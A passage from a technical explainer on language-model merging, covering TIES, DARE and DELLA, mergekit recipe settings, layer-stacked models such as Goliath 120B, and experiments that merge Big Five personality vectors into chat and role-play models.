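| Plain average | 0.325 | −0.45 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| TIES | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |

B's change to the first weight has disappeared, and A's is back at full strength. Trimming has also removed every change to the last two weights, although both parents had changed each of them in the same direction. TIES is based on the assumption that small changes matter little, but it measures size relative to the same model's other changes. A's change of 0.5 was trimmed only because A's changes of 0.9 and −0.6 were larger.

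Trimming keeps the same fraction of each parent's changes, but the vote compares their raw sizes. If B's maker had trained it harder and every change in B were four times as large, the vote on the first weight would be 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so B would win and A's 0.9 would be dropped instead. Methods that select by size therefore favour the parent that fine-tuning changed more, which may not be the one whose character the person merging the models wants. Choudhary and colleagues measured how such an imbalance affects refusals in their Gemma merges.

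In *DELLA-Merging*, Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024) used TIES to combine WizardLM, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, with a model fine-tuned to write code. The chat model's manner took over, and the merge gave chat-like answers instead of ones structured like code. It scored 9.6 on a set of Python problems, compared with 27.0 for the code model. Deep and colleagues blame TIES for not enlarging the surviving changes after trimming. Their figures suggest that the vote was at least as responsible, since the same trimming without a vote scored 34.6. With no trimming at all, the merge scored 33.2 without the vote and zero with it. They tuned the settings for each method, so these comparisons aren't perfectly controlled, but the gaps are large.

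### DARE and DELLA

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", ignores size. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced it after finding that most of the changes made by ordinary fine-tuning are redundant. For every weight, the program drops the change with probability $p$, setting it to zero. It then divides each surviving change by $1-p$. With $p=0.5$, one run on A might keep the second and third changes and produce (0, −1.2, 0.2, 0). Another run would keep a different selection. A change of size $\delta$ has an average value over many runs of

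$$p\cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-p} = \delta,$$

so the dropping leaves every change intact on average. Any single run is noisy, but each output of a layer adds up thousands of weights multiplied by their inputs, and much of the noise cancels. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes, and 99% in a 70-billion-parameter model, with little effect on ability. Without the rescaling, dropping 30% or 40% already did noticeable harm.

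The noise grows with the size of the changes. Its variance for one weight is $\delta^2 p/(1-p)$, or nine times the squared change at $p=0.9$. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changes weights by less than 0.002. Continuing a model's original training on a large body of new text can change them by about 0.03, and DARE then stops working. Lee and colleagues got a result consistent with this when they merged a mathematics model and a coding model, both made by long further training. The ancestor's benchmark mean was 68.0, compared with 49.5 for plain averaging and 30.0 for DARE with $p=0.9$.

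Dropping changes at random makes it rarer for both parents to change the same weight. With two parents and $p=0.9$, 81% of the weights keep no change, 18% keep one parent's and 1% keep both. Yet by the averaging argument above, DARE followed by plain addition gives the same result on average as plain addition alone. Plain addition combines both parents' changes on each weight, while DARE usually keeps one parent's change or neither, at random. If two fine-tunes push a layer's output in opposite directions, they still do so after DARE.

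DARE-TIES adds a sign vote to DARE. As the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on Liquid AI's family of small language models, explains, it replaces the trimming step in TIES with random dropping and keeps the sign election and final averaging. At a high drop rate, most surviving changes have no opposing change to the same weight, so the vote keeps them. This may be why adding the vote barely lowered the score of Deep and colleagues' chat-and-code DARE merge, from 33.0 to 32.8. At a low drop rate, the vote has much more effect.

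Deep and colleagues' DELLA is a compromise between the two ways of dropping changes. It ranks the changes in each row of a weight matrix by size, gives larger ones a lower chance of being dropped, and rescales each change it keeps according to that change's own probability. With an average drop rate near one half, A's 0.9 might have a 30% chance of being dropped and its 0.1 a 60% chance. If all the probabilities are equal, DELLA drops changes the way DARE does, and if they are all exactly 0 or 1, it trims them the way TIES does. DELLA then uses the same sign vote, so it too tends to favour the parent with larger changes.

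### Choosing a method and its settings

Arcee AI recommends plain averaging for similar checkpoints, task arithmetic for combining fine-tuned skills, and TIES for merging many models with less interference. Lee and colleagues propose a score for checking whether a merge needs more than plain averaging. They compute it from the variance between parents and the strength of the merge, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a 7-billion-parameter model. Of 22 merges, 15 were harmless under plain averaging, ending within a point of the ancestor's benchmark mean or above it. The other seven collapsed, and the score flagged five of them and none of the harmless ones. Disagreement about signs, which TIES tries to resolve, was a misleading guide to which merges would collapse, because harmless merges tended to have more of it.

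One of the harmless merges combined a mathematics model with EVA, a role-play model, and the result had the same mean benchmark score as the ancestor, 68.1. By default, Lee and colleagues shrink the longer task vectors to the length of the shortest, average them, and divide the result by the number of parents. With two parents, each task vector is therefore added at no more than a quarter of its original length. The merge may have avoided damage because it changed the ancestor so little, and nobody measured how much of EVA's style remained.

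The same doubt applies to PRISM, the method that Lee and colleagues propose for merges likely to collapse. It averages the changes and then removes all but the largest, using a higher cutoff when there is more interference. On the mathematics-and-coding pair, it brought the mean score back up to 67.8, but the total change was only 2.2% as long as the plain average. Shrinking every change by the same factor to reach that total length scored 68.1. PRISM did better at coding than this uniform shrinking, so some skill survived. But a hobbyist who merges two characters wants a model that differs from the ancestor, and a method that avoids collapse mostly by staying close to the ancestor could leave little of either character.

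For ordinary role-play and instruct fine-tunes, it makes sense to start with plain averaging or task arithmetic and move to TIES or DARE only if the blend sounds flat or muddled. Lee and colleagues screened 28 public pairs that didn't include a coding specialist, and none reached half of the score's danger threshold.

The methods share a few settings. In mergekit, "weight" is the number that multiplies a parent's task vector, like α. It takes effect before the sign vote, so raising it can help a parent with small changes. "Density" is the fraction of changes to keep, which is $1-p$ for DARE, and Hugging Face's *Model merge* documentation uses the same word. Lowering the density weakens a parent in TIES, because nothing makes up for the lost changes, but in DARE it adds noise without changing the parent's average strength.

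"Normalization" divides the result by the sum of the weights. If both parents have a weight of 1, the merge is an average with normalization on and a full sum with it off. After a vote, the program divides by the sum of the winners' weights only. In the worked example, where both weights are 0.5, normalization gives the 0.9 in the table, and switching it off gives 0.45. It is best switched off when a weight is negative, because weights of 1 and −0.5 sum to 0.5, so normalizing turns them into 2 and −1, and weights of 1 and −1 sum to zero.

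### Reading a role-play recipe

The twelve-parent storytelling merge built on SniffyOtter uses most of these settings. Its recipe lists each parent's name, weight and density. The last column below is the weight divided by the density, which is the strength of a surviving change when it enters the vote.

| Parents | Weight | Density | Strength of a survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| samantha-mistral-7b and a merge of book-trained models | 0.067 | 0.6 | 0.111 |
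| A philosophy fine-tune of OpenHermes | 0.067 | 0.7 | 0.095 |
| Four parents in the "uncensored" group | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.071 |
| The other two in that group | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.063 |
| Three parents in the "Model Base" group, among them Mistral-7B-storywriter | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.156 |
| SniffyOtter itself | 0.125 | 0.8 | nothing to add |

SniffyOtter's own entry does nothing, because the line `base_model` also names it, and a model minus itself is zero.

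The line `merge_method: dare_ties` drops some of each parent's changes at random, then holds a vote on the direction of the change to each weight. Few changes are dropped here. The twelve densities add up to 8.7, so if every parent changed every weight, an average of nearly nine changes per weight would survive. Almost every weight is therefore contested, and each parent's vote is scaled by its listed weight. If samantha and storywriter made equal and opposite changes and no other parent voted, storywriter would win every time both changes survived. Samantha's change would have to be about 1.4 times as large to win. A companion model's warmth could be reduced far more than its 6.67% share suggests, or less if the other parents happen to change the weights in the same direction.

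The maker gave the personality group the lowest densities. If the aim was to make those models' effect subtler, it probably didn't work, since DARE compensates for a lower density by enlarging the changes it keeps. The recipe also doesn't set normalization, so whether the winning changes are scaled back up after the losing ones are dropped depends on mergekit's default.

The final line, `dtype: bfloat16`, sets the precision of the calculation. Near 0.05, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00024 apart. A change of 0.002 in samantha, which is large for ordinary fine-tuning, contributes about 0.00022 to the merge, less than one step. Smaller changes in samantha are often lost to rounding unless other parents change the same weight in the same direction.

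Naphula avoided some of that rounding in the Slimaki merge by calculating in the more precise float32 format and converting to bfloat16 only to save the result. That recipe also selects by size, but it works with two models at a time and without a common ancestor. It subtracts the first model from the second (the donor), copies the donor's weights where the differences in each tensor are largest, and leaves the rest of the first model unchanged. At the setting Naphula chose, about 12.5% of the weights come from the donor.

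In the second stage, Naphula switched from ranking differences by size to a measure meant to favour those aligned with the first model. The switch makes no practical difference in the published code, because the program calculates one alignment figure for the whole tensor and multiplies every score by it. The cutoff changes by the same factor, so the same weights pass. Makers who compare outputs from the two options would be comparing the same merge, apart from small numerical effects.

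### Searching for coefficients automatically

Ilharco and colleagues chose their coefficients by trying several values and keeping the one that did best on examples held out from training. For each of four tasks, they also took a T5 text model fine-tuned for that task, tried adding each of 427 public task vectors to it, and kept the best. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6.

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since five possible coefficients for each of twelve parents give about 244 million combinations. An evolutionary search tests only a sample of them. It builds a batch of merges with different coefficients, scores each on a set of prompts, discards the worst, and makes the next batch by mixing and slightly altering the coefficients of the best. It repeats this until the scores stop improving. Scoring takes most of the computation, because every candidate has to run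 on every prompt. *MERGE3*, by Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, cuts that computation about 50-fold, enough to run a search on one consumer graphics card. It tests candidates on a small subset of questions and estimates their full scores with item response theory, which exam designers use to infer a student's ability from a few answers.

Another method, AdaMerging, adjusts the coefficients by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights, to make the model more confident in its predictions. It needs only unlabelled text. On the mathematics-and-coding pair, Lee and colleagues got a mean of 67.9 this way, almost the same as the ancestor's score, and only after they also searched for the right overall strength. Confidence is a doubtful target for a role-play model, since a character who always says the most predictable thing is dull.

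Any search for a personality requires a score to represent it. If the score rewarded vivid adjectives, the search would probably select a model that overuses them. Even with a sensible score, the winner of several hundred trials is ahead partly because it was lucky with those particular prompts, so the maker should test it again on prompts the search never used.

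## Stacking layers from different models

A layer-stacked merge copies whole layers from the parent models and runs them one after another. Every weight in the new model is therefore an exact copy of a weight in one parent, whereas averaging, task arithmetic and their variants compute each merged weight from the parents' weights in the same position. The new model is usually deeper than either parent. The method is called "passthrough" in Mergekit, and hobbyists call the results frankenmerges. Because no weight combines the parents' task vectors, the vectors can't interfere as they do in a blend. The risk is that a layer receives inputs unlike any it received in training.

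### Goliath 120B

The best-known stack is Goliath 120B, which OpenRouter's *Goliath 120B* (2023) page dates to 10 November 2023. Its maker, alpindale, built it from two fine-tunes of Llama 2 70B: Xwin, a chat model, and Euryale, a role-play model. Each has 80 layers, numbered 0 to 79. Hugging Face's *Goliath 120B* page lists nine ranges in the form "0, 16". Mergekit leaves out the last number of each range, so the recipe copies these layers:

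| Block | Parent | Layers copied | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Xwin | 0–15 | 16 |
| 2 | Euryale | 8–23 | 16 |
| 3 | Xwin | 17–31 | 15 |
| 4 | Euryale | 25–39 | 15 |
| 5 | Xwin | 33–47 | 15 |
| 6 | Euryale | 41–55 | 15 |
| 7 | Xwin | 49–63 | 15 |
| 8 | Euryale | 57–71 | 15 |
| 9 | Xwin | 65–79 | 15 |

Goliath has 16 + 16 + 7 × 15 = 137 layers, 76 from Xwin and 61 from Euryale. One layer of Llama 2 70B has about 0.856 billion weights, so 137 layers have 117.2 billion. The token embeddings and the output matrix add another 0.5 billion, for a total of about 118 billion. The same calculation gives 69 billion for each 80-layer parent.

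Goliath includes both Xwin's and Euryale's layers at 57 of the 64 positions from 8 to 71, but it never uses the same individual layer twice. The first eight and last eight layers come from Xwin alone, so alpindale expected the Vicuna prompt format to work best, although the Alpaca format also works.

The seven exceptions are Xwin's layers 16, 32, 48 and 64 and Euryale's layers 24, 40 and 56, which are missing from the merge. Xwin's first block, for example, ends at layer 15 and its second starts at layer 17. In the Hugging Face discussion *Goliath-123b using same layer ranges as WinterGoliath-123b?*, a user asked whether alpindale had skipped these layers deliberately or had thought that each range included its last number. The second explanation fits the ranges well. If each range did include its last number, each parent's blocks would join up without a gap, although the final block would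 call for a layer 80, which doesn't exist.

The user hoped that restoring the missing layers would fix Goliath's spelling mistakes. Another hobbyist, llmixer, rebuilt the model without the gaps, checked only that it basically worked, and found that its perplexity seemed higher (worse) than Goliath's. llmixer suggested that the gaps might have been intentional after all, but an accidental omission that happened to help would have produced the same result.

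Other makers copied the recipe, including its gaps. The hobbyist wolfram used the same layer ranges for the first miquliz, a 137-layer stack on Hugging Face that alternates between Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, and lzlv. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) says that almost everyone was using a similar stacking recipe, with very little trial and error to improve it, and proposes an automatic search instead.

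### Why such a stack can work

Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, found Goliath's quality unremarkable but was astonished that it worked at all. Where the first two blocks of layers join, the output of Xwin's layer 15 goes into Euryale's layer 8. In training, Euryale's layer 8 received only the output of layer 7, and no layer received the output of a later layer.

The likely explanation is that a layer doesn't replace the signal it receives but adds something to it:

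$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l),$$

where $x_l$ is the list of numbers entering layer $l$ and $f_l(x_l)$ is what the layer adds. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At Goliath's first seam, Euryale's layer 8 receives

$$x_{16} = x_8 + f_8(x_8) + f_9(x_9) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})$$

instead of $x_8$, with all eight additions coming from Xwin. The sum still contains $x_8$. If the additions are small by comparison, or have little effect on what layer 8 computes, the layer can do roughly its usual work.

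This also requires the two parents to represent information in the residual stream in much the same way, as fine-tunes of the same base model mostly do. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* points out that stacking layers, unlike blending weights, can in principle combine entirely different models. But without some adjustment where one model's layers meet the other's, such a stack would probably produce nonsense.

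Experiments on single models suggest that the middle layers tolerate this kind of rearrangement best. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped layers, reordered them and ran them in parallel without retraining. They found that the middle layers were surprisingly uniform and differed from the first and last layers, and that performance on some kinds of problem held up well after the changes.

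Ng's follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, compared the signals inside Qwen3.5-27B for a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. Averaged over the layers, a sentence and its translation had a cosine similarity of 0.920, compared with 0.882 for two sentences in the same language with different content. The signals for the two languages diverged again in roughly the last ten layers. Four sentences are a tiny sample, but the result fits the idea that the middle layers share a format and the outer layers convert text to and from it.

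### What repeating layers does to ability

Ng tested the idea on Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers, by making 3,240 variants, one for each possible block of consecutive layers. Each variant ran its block twice. Ng scored the variants on 16 very hard arithmetic questions and on social scenarios in which the model had to predict how strongly a person would feel certain emotions. The best variant repeated layers 45 to 51.

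Ng applied this change to a fine-tune of the same model and submitted the result to Hugging Face's public leaderboard, where it came first. Its average rose by 2.61% to 44.75, with gains on five of the six benchmarks, none of which the search had used. Its score on the sixth, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell by 2.05%. A role-player who wants a model to obey a character card may care more about IFEval than about the other five.

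Repeating a single layer nearly always made Qwen2-72B worse, so Ng concluded that middle layers form circuits, groups of layers that work only as a whole. The follow-up on Qwen3.5-27B supports this less than Ng suggests. Ng retested 397 promising variants on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotional scenarios. Repeating layer 33 alone raised the emotional score by 0.0945 and made the model 1.6% larger. Repeating all eight layers from 26 to 33 raised the score only slightly more, by 0.1009, and made the model 12.5% larger.

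The safe region seems to differ between models. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated and deleted every block of layers in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, and tested it on part of a multi-subject exam. Accuracy collapsed when the block included layers from both before and after layer 6. Deleting layers after layer 25 did little harm. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy the most. They also searched for a different arrangement of layers for each question in six models. When an arrangement had corrected an answer, undoing one of its edits usually brought the error back.

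Researchers disagree about how often repeating layers helps. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), repeating four middle layers as much as doubled accuracy on a word-copying test, but only in models that gained layers gradually during training. Ordinary models rarely benefited. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports gains from re-running four middle layers, in tests covering seven model families and 45 model-benchmark pairs. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found modest but consistent gains.

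Of the two papers with positive results on ordinary models, one combines the repeated passes using formulas for solving differential equations, and the other interpolates between passes to keep the signal stable. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) notes that simply running the layers again usually hurts. Goliath runs nearly every middle position twice, without a stabilising step or a carefully chosen block, so these gains are weak evidence in its favour. *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) copied only the attention parts of layers and found that the first layers were often the ones worth duplicating.

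### Separating depth from the mixture of characters

Goliath has 57 more layers than Xwin, and 61 of its layers come from a role-play model. If it writes more vividly than Xwin, either difference could be the cause. Stacking a model with itself adds layers without adding a second model's personality.

The hobbyist mlabonne made *Meta-Llama-3-120B-Instruct* by stacking layers from Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct. According to its Hugging Face page, the model has seven blocks of 20 layers, 140 in total. Each block starts ten layers after the start of the previous one, so layers 10 to 69 run twice. mlabonne calls the model "quite unhinged" but praises its writing style, and mentions occasional typos and a tendency to use capital letters. mlabonne recommends it for creative writing and warns that it struggles with other tasks.

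That stack included no role-play model, so depth alone can apparently produce some of the erratic flair that people enjoy in stacked models. The typos also show that a stack built from a single model can develop something like Goliath's spelling problem.

Some of Ng's single-model stacks changed character far more. The good ones seemed subtly sharper in conversation, though Ng says he may have imagined this. Others stuttered or got stuck in loops. One produced "Let's act like cowboys! Yeehaw!" for no reason, followed by pages of "hahaha" with cowboy references. Ng speculates that a doubled "creativity" circuit had overwhelmed one for "social appropriateness", but never identified either circuit. A maker who saw the same persona in a stack of two characters would naturally attribute it to one of the parents, perhaps wrongly, since here it appeared when only one model's layers were stacked.

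Adding layers doesn't always have such dramatic effects. wolfram's stack of Miqu with itself uses the same layer ranges as mlabonne's model. Its Hugging Face page, *miqu-1-120b*, quotes a delighted user who found the model "slow as Christmas" but remarkably true to its context. The user had asked for a sarcastic, insulting assistant and repeatedly told it not to apologise, but the model still followed its jabs with a kind remark.

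The kindness presumably came from Miqu's training, since the stack contains no other model. But the extra layers may have made the model worse at following the instruction to stop. In Hugging Face's *Llama 3 Experiments*, a maker who stacked an 8-billion-parameter model with itself saw a similar trade-off. The stacked model gave a more thought-out answer to a test prompt but didn't fully follow the required format and instructions. Together with Ng's IFEval result, this suggests that stacking can make a model worse at following instructions, although two of the three observations are one person's impressions.

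wolfram's second miquliz allows a closer comparison. It combines Miqu with lzlv and, like miqu-1-120b, has 140 layers, so giving both models the same prompts would show what lzlv adds at equal depth. On Hugging Face's *miquliz-120b-v2.0* page, wolfram credits an improved recipe for top marks in wolfram's own tests and displays long conversations with Amy, a warm and devoted companion. Amy is poor evidence of the stack's character, as wolfram openly says that her personality comes mostly from the prompt. A fair comparison would leave her out.

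A merge can also mix layers from two models without adding any. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models Before and After Alignment*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) took the first layers from an instruct model and the rest from the pre-trained model it was built from. They tried every split point in Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers). For each of 500 prompts per task, they generated ten outputs and measured how much these differed in wording and meaning.

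As the instruct model's share grew, the variety of meaning generally moved from the pre-trained model's level towards the instruct model's. The effect of each parent also depended on which layers it supplied. Putting the pre-trained layers first made the wording significantly less varied at 27 to 30 of Llama 2's 31 split points, depending on the task.

In story writing, the merged models' wording was more varied than either parent's at 25 of those 31 split points. More varied wording doesn't necessarily mean better stories, because a slightly broken model also varies its wording, and Sumita and colleagues measured quality only for translation and summarisation. In those tasks, the merges mostly balanced variety and quality better than raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's word choice more random. They also warn that these merges may lose some of the instruct model's safety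 behaviour.

### Memory, speed and typical faults

Every extra layer adds time to every token. If a model has $N$ layers and $m$ of them run twice, each token needs $N+m$ layer passes, as *There Is No Free Loop* sets out. Goliath needs 137 passes and each of its parents needs 80, so Goliath does about 1.7 times the computation. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up about 236 GB, compared with 138 GB for a parent. Compressing the weights to 4 bits reduces these figures to roughly 59 and 35 GB, so two 24 GB gaming cards can hold a parent but not Goliath.

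Stacking a model with itself doesn't have to use more memory for weights. Ng's program stored each repeated layer once and ran it twice, which required only extra computation and a larger cache of intermediate results. This method can't reduce the memory needed for Goliath's weights, because none of its layers is a copy of another.

Very deep stacks can be slow for their size. Hugging Face's *MN-DARKEST-Universe-Infinity-Grand-Horror-Instruct-29B* page describes a 102-layer model, built from Mistral Nemo parts, that generates text more slowly than other models of about 30 billion parameters. Looping is also a common complaint. Hugging Face's *GLM 4.7 Flash Grande 42B A3B GGUF* page, for an enlarged version of a Chinese model, lists loops and odd characters as known issues. It suggests regenerating the reply and says compression may cause some of these problems.

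### Repairing a stack by further training

Training after stacking lets the layers adapt to the ones now next to them. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, took two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined them into a 48-layer model. They note that Undi's Mistral-11B used the same construction at about the same time. The stacked model at first performed worse than the original, then recovered rapidly as they continued training it on general text.

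They credit the quick recovery to a smaller jump at the seam. If they had placed one complete copy after the other, the signal would have gone back 32 layers, from the end of the original network to its beginning. With the trimmed copies, it goes back 16. Goliath has eight seams, but each sends the signal back only seven or eight layers, which may help explain why it works without any repair.

A careful choice of layers can reduce the initial damage. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a Korean-English model built by copying layers from the part of an 8-billion-parameter model where the signal changed least, between layers 7 and 29. According to the paper, the resulting 48-layer model scored about as well as the original before any further training. Another method, LLaMA Pro, inserts copied layers with their outputs set to zero, so they add nothing at first,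 and trains only those layers. Ng suspects that training just the layers on either side of a seam would be enough, but hasn't tried it.

People who make role-play models now train their stacks too. In a post on Hugging Face, DavidAU describes an uncensored 81-layer model made from three fine-tunes of the 40-layer Mistral Nemo. DavidAU then trained it on reasoning examples from GLM 4.7 Flash, and reports that this "stabilized" the stack into a model that works perfectly. Some improvement is plausible, given Kim and colleagues' results, but the post doesn't compare the model with the untrained stack. The GLM examples may also have shaped the finished model's manner, along with its three parent models and its unusual depth.

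BeaverAI made *Theia 21B v2* by adding layers to Mistral Nemo, then training half of the enlarged model's layers on role-play, instructions and plain text. Testers reported better storytelling and richer prose, according to the model's Hugging Face page, but here too, the role-play data might have improved Nemo as much without the extra layers. Training the original Nemo on the same data would show whether the extra layers improve Theia's prose. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) includes this kind of control in its experiments on general ability, which continue training both the original 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B and several 48-layer versions.

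## What happens to tone and personality

Most claims about a blend's character rest on the impressions of its maker and a few testers. These claims are hard to check because the parent models differ in many ways and nobody measured their personalities beforehand. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) avoided both problems in *Personality Vector* by fine-tuning ten parent models, each to show a high or low level of one trait. They then merged these models at many strengths and scored the results.

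### Ten parents with known traits

The traits are the Big Five of psychology: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (being organised and reliable), extraversion, agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The training data, Big5-Chat, has 10,000 dialogues for each of ten conditions, such as high openness or low extraversion. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set separately, which took about 40 minutes per model on two data-centre graphics cards. They subtracted the original weights from each result to get ten task vectors, which they call personality vectors. The starting model was already an instruct model, so the vectors leave out Meta's assistant training.

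To measure the traits, they put the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire, to each model as an interview. An instruction told the model to imagine it was a real person and not a language model. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the replies and scored each trait from 1 (entirely absent) to 5 (strongly present). Ten people scored 400 of the replies by the same procedure, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.92 with GPT-4o's. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

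In a second test, each model wrote 300 words about itself, and a word-counting program called LIWC-22 measured features that earlier research had linked to each trait. For extraversion, these included positive tone and words about belonging.

The fine-tuning itself worked. Meta's original model scored 4.24 for agreeableness, the high-agreeableness model 4.69 and the low-agreeableness model 1.33. For extraversion, the original scored 2.80, the high-extraversion model 4.48 and the low-extraversion model 1.95. The original model was already agreeable and open, so its scores for those two traits could fall much further than they could rise.

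### Turning one trait up or down

Sun and colleagues added each vector to the original model at 20 scaling coefficients, from 0.1 to 2.0, to make 200 merged models. The score for the intended trait rose or fell steadily with the coefficient, with a correlation above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. Another method, which boosts or suppresses trait-related units while the model runs, moved them only between 3.0 and 4.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave similar results.

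At coefficients below 1, the merged models scored between the original model and the fine-tuned one. This suggests that averaging two parent models equally, which halves the changes specific to each, weakens a trait without removing it. But the scores combine many answers, so they could change smoothly even if individual replies flip from one manner to the other.

The low-agreeableness fine-tune already scored 1.33 on a questionnaire scale with a minimum of 1, so doubling its vector could hardly lower the score further. Its self-descriptions changed more clearly. At a coefficient of 1, the model wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it achieve its goal. At 2, it told the reader "you're just a pawn in my game" and promised to throw them away like trash. Raising a coefficient past 1 to strengthen a character may therefore turn it into a caricature while barely changing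 its questionnaire score.

### Adding a trait to an existing character

In the experiment closest to what role-play makers do, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model to speak as particular characters, including Beethoven, Newton, Hermione and Voldemort. They then used DARE to combine a character's task vector, at a coefficient of 0.6, with a personality vector at 1.4.

Merging extraversion into a role-play model of Beethoven raised its extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. When asked whether he was ever shy, the original character recalled an isolated childhood, while the merged one replied, "Shy? Me? I am not shy. I am a master of my craft." Voldemort, merged with low conscientiousness, stopped boasting of his meticulous planning and declared that plans were for the weak. Both replies still sound like their characters.

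However, the coefficients gave the trait much more weight, and the scores don't measure how much of the Beethoven character the merged model kept. The model might have the right swagger but no longer be able to name Beethoven's teachers. Testing this would require questions about his life, asked before and after the merge.

The vectors also worked on Korean and Chinese fine-tunes of the same Llama model, although the personality training was all in English. The high-extraversion vector raised the Korean model's score from 3.15 to 4.44 and the Chinese model's from 2.25 to 3.75. The low-extraversion vector lowered them only to 3.00 and 2.13, changes so small that a user might never notice them. The larger effect of the high-extraversion vector suggests that it contains more than lively English words.

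### Five traits at once

A full character needs several traits. Sun and colleagues combined five vectors, one for each Big Five trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low, at coefficients from 0.1 to 0.4. They stopped at 0.4 because higher coefficient totals made the models worse at following instructions. The table gives the correlation between the coefficients and the questionnaire scores, averaged over the five traits.

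| Method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.575 | 0.548 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.646 | 0.613 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.313 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.608 |
| Adjectives in the prompt, no merging | 0.834 | 0.883 |

Sun and colleagues blame interference for the drop from above 0.9 to about 0.58. The ten vectors all overlap, with cosine similarities above 0.3, whereas unrelated vectors with billions of entries would have similarities very close to zero. Even the high and low vectors for the same trait point partly in the same direction. The vectors probably overlap because all ten models, whatever their trait, learned to chat like a person describing everyday life.

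This has an awkward consequence for the sum. Write each vector as $s + d_i$, where $s$ stands for the changes that all of them share and $d_i$ for the changes specific to one trait. Adding five vectors at 0.4 gives

$$0.4\sum_{i=1}^{5}(s+d_i) = 2s + 0.4\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i.$$

The merge adds the shared chatting style at double strength and each trait at less than half strength. Role-play parent models trained on similar fiction probably overlap in the same way, so adding several together may contribute far more generic role-play style than anything distinctive.

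Interference probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the range of coefficients also shrank. If scores followed a straight line with the same random scatter everywhere, a correlation of 0.95 over coefficients from −2 to 2 (counting low-trait vectors as negative) would fall to about 0.57 over −0.4 to 0.4, even without interference. Real scores flatten near the ends of the scale, so the effect is likely to be smaller. The narrower range also handicaps merging in the comparison with prompts, which could specify a trait at any strength from "a bit" to "very". But model makers face the same limit if they can't raise five coefficients without harming the model.

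This problem doesn't affect the gain from DARE, since all the merges used the same range. The gain also appeared in both models. But Sun and colleagues tried several DARE settings and picked the best by this same kind of correlation, which may account for part of the gain.

They gave all five traits the same coefficient. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proposes a way to choose a separate coefficient for each specialist model when building a persona. The method estimates the coefficients from pairs of replies and a judgement between the two replies in each pair. Such comparisons suit personality better than a benchmark score does, because people can often tell which of two replies sounds more like a character without being able to say why.

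### Subtraction doesn't produce the opposite character

If adding a high-extraversion vector makes a model outgoing, subtracting it might be expected to make the model shy. Sun and colleagues subtracted each of the ten vectors from the original Llama model at full strength, with these results:

| Trait | Original model | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
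| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

The paper states that subtracting a low-trait vector increased the trait, but its scores contradict this. After the subtraction, all five trait scores were below the original model's, though the difference for extraversion was negligible. Subtracting the low-trait vector lowered the scores less than subtracting the high-trait vector did.

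Comparing the two columns roughly separates the causes. Openness fell by 1.96 after one subtraction and by 0.80 after the other. The average fall, 1.38, is common to both subtractions, and the 0.58 by which each differs from that average depends on which end of the trait it removed. The common part is larger for all five traits, although for extraversion it is only 0.75 against 0.70. The vectors therefore contain some information about the trait, but subtracting one mostly removes something else.

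After subtraction, the models' replies began to include disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", even though the instruction told them to imagine being a real person. Sun and colleagues conclude that subtraction also removes some general ability to converse. A scorer whose lowest mark means "trait absent" may give a model that denies having feelings low marks on every trait, even though the denial doesn't make it shy, careless or cruel. The neuroticism row shows this clearly, because subtracting the vector for a calm personality should have made the model more anxious, but GPT-4o scored it as calmer than before.

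Subtraction did work in Ilharco and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments, where the goal was to remove a habit and a bland reply counted as success. A maker who wants a colder character needs replies that are actually cold, and would do better to add a cold parent than to subtract a warm one. In the Llama experiments, adding the low-agreeableness vector lowered the score to 1.33, while subtracting the high-agreeableness vector lowered it only to 2.60 and also produced the disclaimers.

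### Style arithmetic

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, used a subtraction that avoids much of this problem. They fine-tuned two models on the same questions with answers in opposite styles, then subtracted one model from the other:

$$\sigma = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}.$$

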